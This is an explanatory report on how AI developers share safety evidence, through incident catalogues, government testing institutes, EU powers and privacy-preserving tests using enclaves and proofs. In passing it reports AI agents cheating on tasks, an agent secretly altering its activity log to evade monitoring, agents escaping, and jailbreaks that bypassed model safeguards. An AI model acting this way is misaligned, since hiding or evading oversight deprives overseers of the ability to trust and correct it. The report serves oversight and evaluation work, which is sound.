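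This last finding offers limited reassurance, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

Like the aviation database, the catalogue can't show how common the behaviour is. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are the documents a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more than OpenAI, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. A company that published nothing would have no public incidents, however its agents behaved. METR also chose the 18 incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions in which it found that a model had cheated.

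Private reporting ought to help correct this imbalance, but it supplied only two of the 44 incidents.

### Four possible sources

Companies may hold back partly because removing their names might not hide their identities. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed anonymising reports to protect developers' reputations, but cautioned that readers could sometimes infer the developer from the tests it had run.

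Suppose four developers take part in an assessment, and the evaluator publishes the list of participants, as METR did. One developer reports that an agent stuck on a coding task secretly altered its own activity log. The evaluator publishes the incident without the company's name. If readers know nothing else, each of the four is equally likely to be the source.

Now suppose the report adds that nobody noticed for a week because the monitoring system read only a summary of the agent's reasoning. If people in the industry know that only C monitors its agents this way, that detail identifies C even though the report doesn't name it.

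Two vaguer details can also identify the company when combined. If one fits only B and C, and another fits only C and D, then only C fits both. Rivals A, B and D each know that the incident wasn't theirs, so they have only three suspects to consider. If all three truthfully deny it in public, anyone can identify C without a technical detail. METR trains its staff not to give revealing denials, but it can't stop the companies from giving them.

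In aviation, the same amount of detail is much less revealing. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026. If each came from a different pilot, a detail that ruled out 99% of the pilots would still leave about 47.

The evaluator could protect C by cutting the sentence about the summary, but that sentence is the useful part of the report because it would warn other companies not to build their monitors the same way. The evaluator could instead wait until more companies used similar monitors, but this would delay the warning, perhaps until others had repeated the mistake. It could also publish only a general recommendation to monitor the full reasoning, but then other companies would have to act on it without seeing the evidence.

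Kolt and colleagues suggest giving governments incident reports with the names included, and giving other developers and outside experts the anonymous version. Developers would receive reports only if they also contribute them, which gives companies a reason to take part. Giving governments the names would let them follow up on incidents, but it would also bring back the problem that led the FAA to turn to NASA. If the body that receives the names can also punish the company, the company has a reason to stay silent.

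### Who could do NASA's job for AI

Support for copying aviation has grown since the summer of 2026. In August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected and look for recurring failures. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

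Accascina liked the comparison with aviation but noticed that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could only observe. Accascina wanted individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to become public by default, and did not want the company involved to decide alone whether publication was safe.

A reader commenting on CircleID argued that pilots file reports partly because doing so earns them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would struggle to win support for offering AI companies the same after a summer in which AI agents escaped. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it. An AI company is often the only one that knows about an incident on its own systems, so it risks less than a pilot does by staying silent. Accascina conceded the point but replied that SAFE would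 at least provide a common system of record.

Outsiders also can't check an anonymous AI report the way Los Angeles airport could check its taxiway, though other developers can test their own systems for the same weakness.

At a virtual leaders' meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Countries would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. Agreeing on categories will take work, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what counts as an AI incident.

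Wong also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of these models comes from their developers, although the businesses and governments that use them encounter serious failures too. Reports from these users would be easier to keep anonymous, because a hospital or bank is much harder to identify among thousands of customers than a developer is among four. A report might still reveal whose model had failed, but the developer would no longer decide whether to send it.

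## Government testing institutes as the go-between

The FAA turned to NASA because pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. AI companies have a similar worry when they show an unreleased model to a government. In the United States and Britain, they mostly go through a government testing institute that has no power to stop a release, but other parts of the same government may have that power. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release.

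### What the institutes receive

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

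Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, to show what someone could do with the model after getting past its defences. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can draw on knowledge of threats that they couldn't share with a company. Evaluators from across the government may take part, so a company that signs with a standards body is also showing its model to people who work on national security.

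The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all given it access before release, according to the think tank CEPA. This access is voluntary, so companies choose which governments can test their models. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, AISI was the only body outside the United States that could test its safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) mentions that central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left at a disadvantage.

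Both institutes mainly test models. METR's reviews of Anthropic also drew on internal records and staff interviews, which are better evidence of how a company behaves. A government that has only tested a model may know a lot about the model's hacking ability but very little about whether the developer ignored a warning.

### What they give back

In return, skilled testers search the company's models for weaknesses. AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reported that all of them were fixed before release. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has also said that its work with the American institute led to insights into two new vulnerabilities.

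The two institutes work closely together. NIST announced in 2024 that its institute would work with the British one on the US institute's feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, described the partnership to CEPA as "very robust" and linked it to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain. A company that confides in one institute should probably assume that the other may learn the main findings.

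The public learns more from the British institute than from the American one. AISI publishes methods and findings, and its assessment of Mythos came out within a week. The 2024 American agreements did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI's openness doesn't give it any say over a release, as its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may well have worked, but readers had only OpenAI's word for it, on a model that AISI rated the best in the world at individual hacking tasks.

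### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying agency. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

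Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model meets that definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing one.

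The Congressional Research Service saw risks whether or not developers take part. A major developer could decline, which would leave a gap in the government's knowledge. A developer that took part might face more probing questions about its model's architecture, its training data and the results of its own security tests. Holding this sensitive material would also make federal systems a more attractive target for hackers.

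Under the order, access is to come with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and with limits on how the government may use what it gets. For a discloser, the limits on use may matter most. Suppose a company shows the NSA a test in which its model broke into a simulated power grid. The limits would determine whether another agency could rely on that test to block the model. The FAA has a public rule that covers the equivalent question for pilots.

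Any American answer would be in the framework that the administration reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to AISI, the more open of the two institutes. If the framework restricts sharing, the public could lose findings from AISI without knowing why.

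### The order of 12 June

Ten days after the president signed the order, and well before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

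On 12 June, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to Anthropic, the order's wording would also have covered the British officials who had just helped with the testing.

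The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given only verbal evidence and had not explained their specific concern in the letter. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too.

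Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in one case, the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It added that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. If so, the ban did little to keep that ability away from attackers. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders took a similar view in an open letter.

A senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging [Anthropic] for hours to work with us". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes the official and also mentions reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was stubborn or the government was hasty, because the talks were private and the government never publicly identified a specific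 threat.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the public has only Anthropic's account of that assessment. The assessment is awkward for the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, because another of the department's offices had found the safeguards inadequate.

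### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out some of the terms in the letter that ended the controls. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models".

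Anthropic also published its own commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this builds on nearly two years of cooperation, and Anthropic may have been willing to do it anyway. But its best models had just spent more than two weeks under a ban, so it wasn't in a strong position to refuse.

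OpenAI had a similar but less dramatic experience with GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch in late June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

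Conner, who works on technology policy at the progressive Center for American Progress, had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amounted to licensing. Conner wrote that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. That seems right, because a request is harder to refuse when the official making it has just shut down a competitor's product. OpenAI's compliance doesn't prove that it felt threatened, since it also needs good relations with the government for other reasons, but it had planned to do something else.

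### Whether disclosure costs control

The report behind the order came from Amazon's researchers, so this is not quite a case of a company suffering for confiding in a government. Anthropic could have refused all government testing and still received the order, and it would then have had no CAISI results to cite in its defence. Once a model is public, other people can find its weaknesses and tell the government, so silence protects the developer much less than it did before release.

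A developer gains much more from staying silent when nobody else has the evidence. Suppose a developer finds in private tests that its next model can take over a hospital's network. If the developer tells CAISI, officials may help fix the problem, or they may pass the result to someone who delays the release for months. If it tells nobody, it can work on the problem on its own schedule. A developer that trusts the government to be reasonable will probably still report the result, but the events of June may make others hesitate.

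The Atlantic Council warned that companies might stop sharing information with CAISI if it could trigger enforcement, and recommended that the threshold for a review not depend on what they volunteer. It also recommended that CAISI conduct safety reviews, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict a model only if CAISI had made a written finding against it. Requiring a finding would be an improvement on June, but it works against the first recommendation. Because CAISI's finding could lead to a restriction, a company would have reason to be careful about everything it shows CAISI, however the review began.

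A private evaluator such as METR can't do this kind of damage. If it finds something alarming, the company may get bad publicity but still decides for itself what to change. However, METR can often make its findings public, while the American institute can keep its findings inside the government, so a company that fears embarrassment more than interference might prefer the institute.

### The case for the power to block a model

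The government has a strong case. Testers who can only give advice may find that a model would help attackers cut off a city's electricity, but be unable to stop the company from releasing it. AISI faced a mild version of this problem when it could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Governments also have secret intelligence about who is planning attacks, and they are responsible for the people an attack would harm.

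Many of the critics accept this. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Conner thought the action against Mythos might even have been legitimate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, conceded that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

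They object to the way the government uses the power. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the June order invokes no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose licensing without such a statute. Informal requests avoid court review because a company that agrees to one has nothing to challenge. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the requests to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

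Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gave the hypothetical examples of an administration that might give early access to one political party's campaign organisation, or might hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March and the two were still in court.

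The government has fair reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train their models to pass published tests, and foreign governments could learn from them which kinds of attack worry American intelligence. De Mooy answers that export rules on encryption used to have published thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A model's hacking ability is harder to sum up in one number, so a public threshold for AI would be cruder. But protecting the tests doesn't require the government to withhold how long a review lasts, how a company can appeal, or what officials may do with the evidence.

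The secret part of the system may be larger than the events of June suggest. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examined unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The report doesn't identify the models or give the reasons, so readers can't judge whether the decisions were good.

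### Cryptographic weaknesses

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government a more dangerous kind of evidence. While testing its unreleased models, each company had discovered mathematical flaws in encryption that parts of the internet rely on. VandeHei wrote that the private conversations had been going on since the summer, that Google was involved to a lesser extent, and that the companies had informed the NSA and CAISI.

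On 2 December, the NSA publicly advised an immediate move to newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the government had been referring to their discoveries. Google did not join the statement, so the evidence for its involvement comes from VandeHei's reporting.

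The government was a much better recipient than a private evaluator would have been. METR could have confirmed the findings, but it couldn't have told every bank and agency to change its encryption. Publishing the findings immediately could have helped attackers before anyone had time to switch. Although a government's ability to act is a drawback for a company that wants to release a model, it was the main reason to go to the government in this case.

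The companies and the government shared control over the disclosure. The companies said they had consulted officials closely on what to reveal and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates. The public knows that the weaknesses exist, that the companies see no immediate threat, and that both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The early move is useful evidence because it is expensive, which suggests that the companies take the problem seriously.

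Outsiders can't check the rest. In particular, they can't confirm the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly, because the companies are withholding the dates. Hiding the methods is clearly sensible. The case for hiding the dates is weaker, though a rival could perhaps use them to estimate how fast the models are improving.

The disclosure also led the NSA to ask the companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and linked it partly to a fear that China could steal the work. It isn't clear whether every company agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that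 they are continuing. If so, they told the government about an alarming finding and still kept control over what to study next.

### The European Commission's compulsory powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance, so the EU doesn't have to rely on companies' goodwill.

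Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

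In return, the Commission must keep the company's information confidential. Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep that data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. The experts it appoints have the same duty. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries only under an agreement that protects it adequately.

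These rules protect a company from its competitors but not from the Commission, which collects the evidence to enforce the law. A developer in Europe therefore has less control over its evidence than it would have on paper under the American framework, but it can read the terms in advance and challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A company deciding how much to put in writing may find these strict rules easier to accept than lenient ones it can't read.

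Compelling disclosure works best when the regulator already knows what to ask for. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when CAISI and AISI do much of their most useful work. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses in unreleased models, so a request for a released model's documents would probably have missed them.

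## Tests that reveal a result but not the model

METR, NASA and CAISI all rely on trusted people to inspect a discloser's secrets. A computer can do part of this job without anyone seeing the secrets. It runs an evaluator's test on a company's model and releases only the score, keeping the model from the evaluator and the test from the company. Arms control researchers have designed devices on a similar principle to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

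The company mainly wants to protect its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour, while the evaluator mainly wants to protect its questions, because a company that has seen them can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem. Evaluators usually send their questions to the company's own computers, which have to read them to answer. The company may promise not to keep a copy, but the evaluator can't check.

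Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI company would have little need for such detection, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself. Accidents are probably more common than cheating. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

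### One test, step by step

Suppose a company wants to show that its model knows little about making biological weapons, and an evaluator has 500 secret multiple-choice questions on the subject. They could use a protocol close to the one that *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) designs and prototypes.

The company first publishes a *commitment* to its model. It runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but if the company later swaps in another model, anyone who can compare that model's hash with the published one will notice.

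The two sides then agree on a program that sends the questions to the model, grades the answers and outputs one number. Both can read the program and calculate its fingerprint.

They run it in a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The chip creates an encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that physically inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

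Before sending anything, each side asks for a *hardware attestation*, a signed report from the chip showing which program it has loaded. The chip maker builds secret numbers into every chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. The maker also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature is genuine. The report contains fingerprints of the software in the enclave, from the lowest layers up to the test program, and each side compares them with the fingerprints it expects. Each side also includes a fresh random number in its request so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

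A matching fingerprint is useful only if people know what software it stands for. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be open source and to produce the same program whenever anyone compiles it. Then a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different fingerprint.

If everything matches, the company sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. The program calculates the fingerprint of the received weights and runs the test only if it matches the published one. Suppose the model gets 130 questions right. With four choices per question, guessing would get about 125 right, so the model seems to know very little. The enclave releases the score with a signed report that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program, and then shuts down. Schnabl and colleagues put such reports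 in a public log.

A score out of 500 has only 501 possible values, so it can carry at most nine bits of information. Even if the evaluator had hidden malicious code in the program, one run could not leak any meaningful part of the weights, which take up billions of bits.

| Step | What the company learns | What the evaluator learns | Which question the step helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model's fingerprint | Nothing | Which model the company has committed to | Whether the result concerns the system in use, if someone can check that system's fingerprint |
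| Agree on the program | How the test works, but not the questions | What the program will do with the model | None by itself |
| Check the hardware attestation | That only the agreed program will handle its weights | That only the agreed program will handle its questions | Whether the result is authentic |
| Load the model and the questions | Nothing about the questions | That the weights match the fingerprint | Whether the result is authentic |
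| Release the score | The score | The score | Whether the evidence is complete, but only if the log shows every run |

The protocol does least to ensure completeness, meaning that every result is reported. A company could test many versions of its model and publish only the best result, and the report would still be genuine. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer. The log would need to record every test before anyone knew the score, so that a missing result would be noticeable.

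The company also keeps its usual say over scope, because it has to approve the program. Whoever sets up the enclave can turn it off, so a company that hosts the test can withdraw at any point before the score comes out.

In real tests, the programs themselves may contain secrets. For example, the code that runs a model can reveal its architecture. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These would include adding two lists of numbers but not sending data over a network.

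### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's tests, so no real secrets were at risk. The exercise took 28 minutes, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

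The evaluators could also see the model's full architecture, which most companies with a secret model would not accept. OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had fallen short of its central aim, since neither side had protected anything confidential.

Google DeepMind announced a more realistic pilot in August 2026, using its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, tested the model with prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute separately used its own secret prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in a Singaporean context.

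AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, while Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. People can catch mistakes that a simple grading program would miss, so this probably improved the test, but full answers also reveal more about a model than a score does.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presented the pilot as a way to build trust in test results. However, the technical report gives no scores, so the public learned that such a test is possible but learned nothing about how safe the model is.

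Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, acknowledge gaps in the pilot. Google found it too hard to replace all the proprietary software that Gemini uses, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect or restrict all the code that handled its prompts. Outsiders also can't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system, and the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

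This reliance on Google is the most serious weakness. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to cheat. Here the cloud company was also the company under test, and it helped to vouch for the enclave. Google had little reason to cheat in a friendly pilot with a small model, but the same arrangement would be much less convincing if a regulator suspected Google of hiding something. Using another company's cloud would help (the 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's), but a developer would then have to put its most valuable files on someone else's machines and trust the enclave to protect them.

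Running a model inside an enclave now adds little time or expense. Schnabl and colleagues' 2025 prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. This cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics processor (GPU) and was about 100 times slower. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which slow the work by less than 5%. Examining a model's internals inside an enclave causes a larger slowdown. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave computing, reported that the think tank Pour Demain measured a slowdown of 33–38% when it used tools for this.

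Scale is still a problem, because the Gemini pilot used a single GPU and the largest models need many. The timing of messages between GPUs could also leak information about a model. Legal agreements and code review cause the main delays for tests that are already possible. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software, and wants the results to inform voluntary standards.

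### Trusting the chip

Someone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip maker. If the chip maker's secret numbers or certification keys leaked, an attacker could forge attestations for programs that had never run. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. Two companies that already keep their data on the same brand of chip would probably accept this level of trust.

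The parties could repeat the test on chips from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that recipients could then choose which attestation to believe, but that the secrets would be less safe because a single broken enclave could leak them. A company worried about theft would therefore want fewer chips than a recipient worried about false results.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by watching patterns in their memory use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 GPU, which both pilots used, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That matters most if the company under test keeps the machine in its own building, so evaluators would do better to insist on a neutral site.

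Mistakes in the surrounding software may be a more ordinary danger. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp feature that uses enclaves to process private messages with AI, and found several flaws that compromised users' privacy. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, patched them. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the firm warns that any input the attestation leaves out can become a weakness. (A "TEE", or trusted execution environment, is an enclave.) Meta has far more security engineers than a typical evaluator, so a small institute that builds its own system should expect to make similar mistakes.

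### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. For an AI test, the statement could be that the model with a given fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question. Roughly, the company turns each step of the model's arithmetic into equations, and the proof lets a checker test them at random points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail this check, and random masking hides the model's weights.

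In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed collecting such proofs into a certificate that a secret model had reached a stated score. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check. Their method hides the model but uses public questions. Even if the evaluator kept the questions from the public, the company would have to see them to run the model and make the proof. An enclave can keep both the model and the questions secret, which is a big advantage if the company might train on the test.

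Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter Meta model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It handles about 110 tokens per second for the same model on one H100 GPU. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in around 17 seconds.

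At that speed, a company could prove 500 answers of this length in about 78 minutes on one GPU, and the evaluator could check them in less than two and a half hours, which is practical for a test. But making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so companies are unlikely to prove every reply they send to customers.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one people use. Language models normally work with rounded decimals and choose some of their words at random, while FlashProve's proofs cover a version that uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with this version, and none matched its first choice at every position. The two versions may still get similar scores,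 but an evaluator should test both before treating a proof about one as evidence about the other.

FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. That would be enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a long conversation in which a model coaches someone through an experiment. Anthropic also tested checking every token and found no measurable difference in speed. The system doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof could leak some information about the weights.

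*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes proofs that cover longer replies, up to 16,384 tokens, and include the random choice of words. With a 32-billion-parameter model, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about six cents. The proofs are not zero-knowledge and would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove full replies from commercial services without revealing the weights.

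For most private tests, an enclave is the better choice today because it needs much less computation and keeps the evaluator's questions private. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense if the recipient doesn't trust any chip maker, or if a result has to stay convincing for years, since someone may break a chip's security after the test and make its old attestations less convincing.

### A proof that convinces only one recipient

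Anyone can check an ordinary cryptographic proof at any later time. Solberg counts this as an advantage, but a company that wants to control who can verify its results may not. If it sends a regulator a proof that its model got 310 of the 500 questions right, the regulator can pass it to a court, a journalist or a foreign government, and each of them can confirm that it is genuine. The same is true of a signed report from an enclave.

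A *designated-verifier proof* can convince only one chosen recipient. Cryptographers have known how to make them since the 1990s. The recipient has a private key, a secret number that nobody else knows. The company proves only that either the model scored 310 or whoever made the proof knows the recipient's key, without revealing which is true.

The regulator can conclude that the model scored 310 because it knows that it didn't make the proof itself and that nobody else has its key. A journalist who obtains the proof can't draw the same conclusion, because the regulator could have used its key to make an equally convincing proof of any score. The regulator can still tell the journalist the score, but the journalist would have to trust the regulator.

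This is a technical form of deniability, since the company never has to confirm that the evidence is its own. Emails, travel records or a published fingerprint of the model could still show that the company took part. The recipient could also undermine this deniability by keeping its key in an enclave, with an attestation that nobody has ever used the key to make a proof. Outsiders could then rule out a forgery, so a careful company would want to know how the recipient had created and stored its key.

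FlashProve and Sable both produce ordinary proofs. The designated kind suits a recipient that can act on what it knows without persuading anyone else, such as an agency strengthening its own defences. It suits a regulator less well, because a court might reasonably refuse to accept evidence that the regulator could have made up. It could also help a regulator avoid blame, because officials who did nothing about a frightening score could later deny that the proof was real.

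### Opening 300 records

Companies also have safety evidence besides test results, such as records of what their AI agents did and what their monitors flagged. A company with 100,000 of these records, many of them too sensitive to hand over, can commit to all of them at once and then open only a few.

The company calculates a fingerprint for each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one remains, which it publishes. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the company later open any one record and show that it belonged to the original set by supplying a chain of about 17 fingerprints. The other records stay private.

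The evaluator then chooses 300 records at random. It has to choose after the company has committed, or the company could correct only those 300. If 1% of the records are false, each chosen record has a 99% chance of being true, and the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluator therefore has about a 95% chance of opening at least one false record. This chance hardly depends on the size of the collection, so choosing 300 would work about as well for ten million records.

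The calculation assumes that the evaluator can recognise a false record, perhaps by running the model again or comparing the record with another log. A commitment shows only that the company hasn't changed a record since committing to it, so the evaluator can't use it to detect a record that was false from the start.

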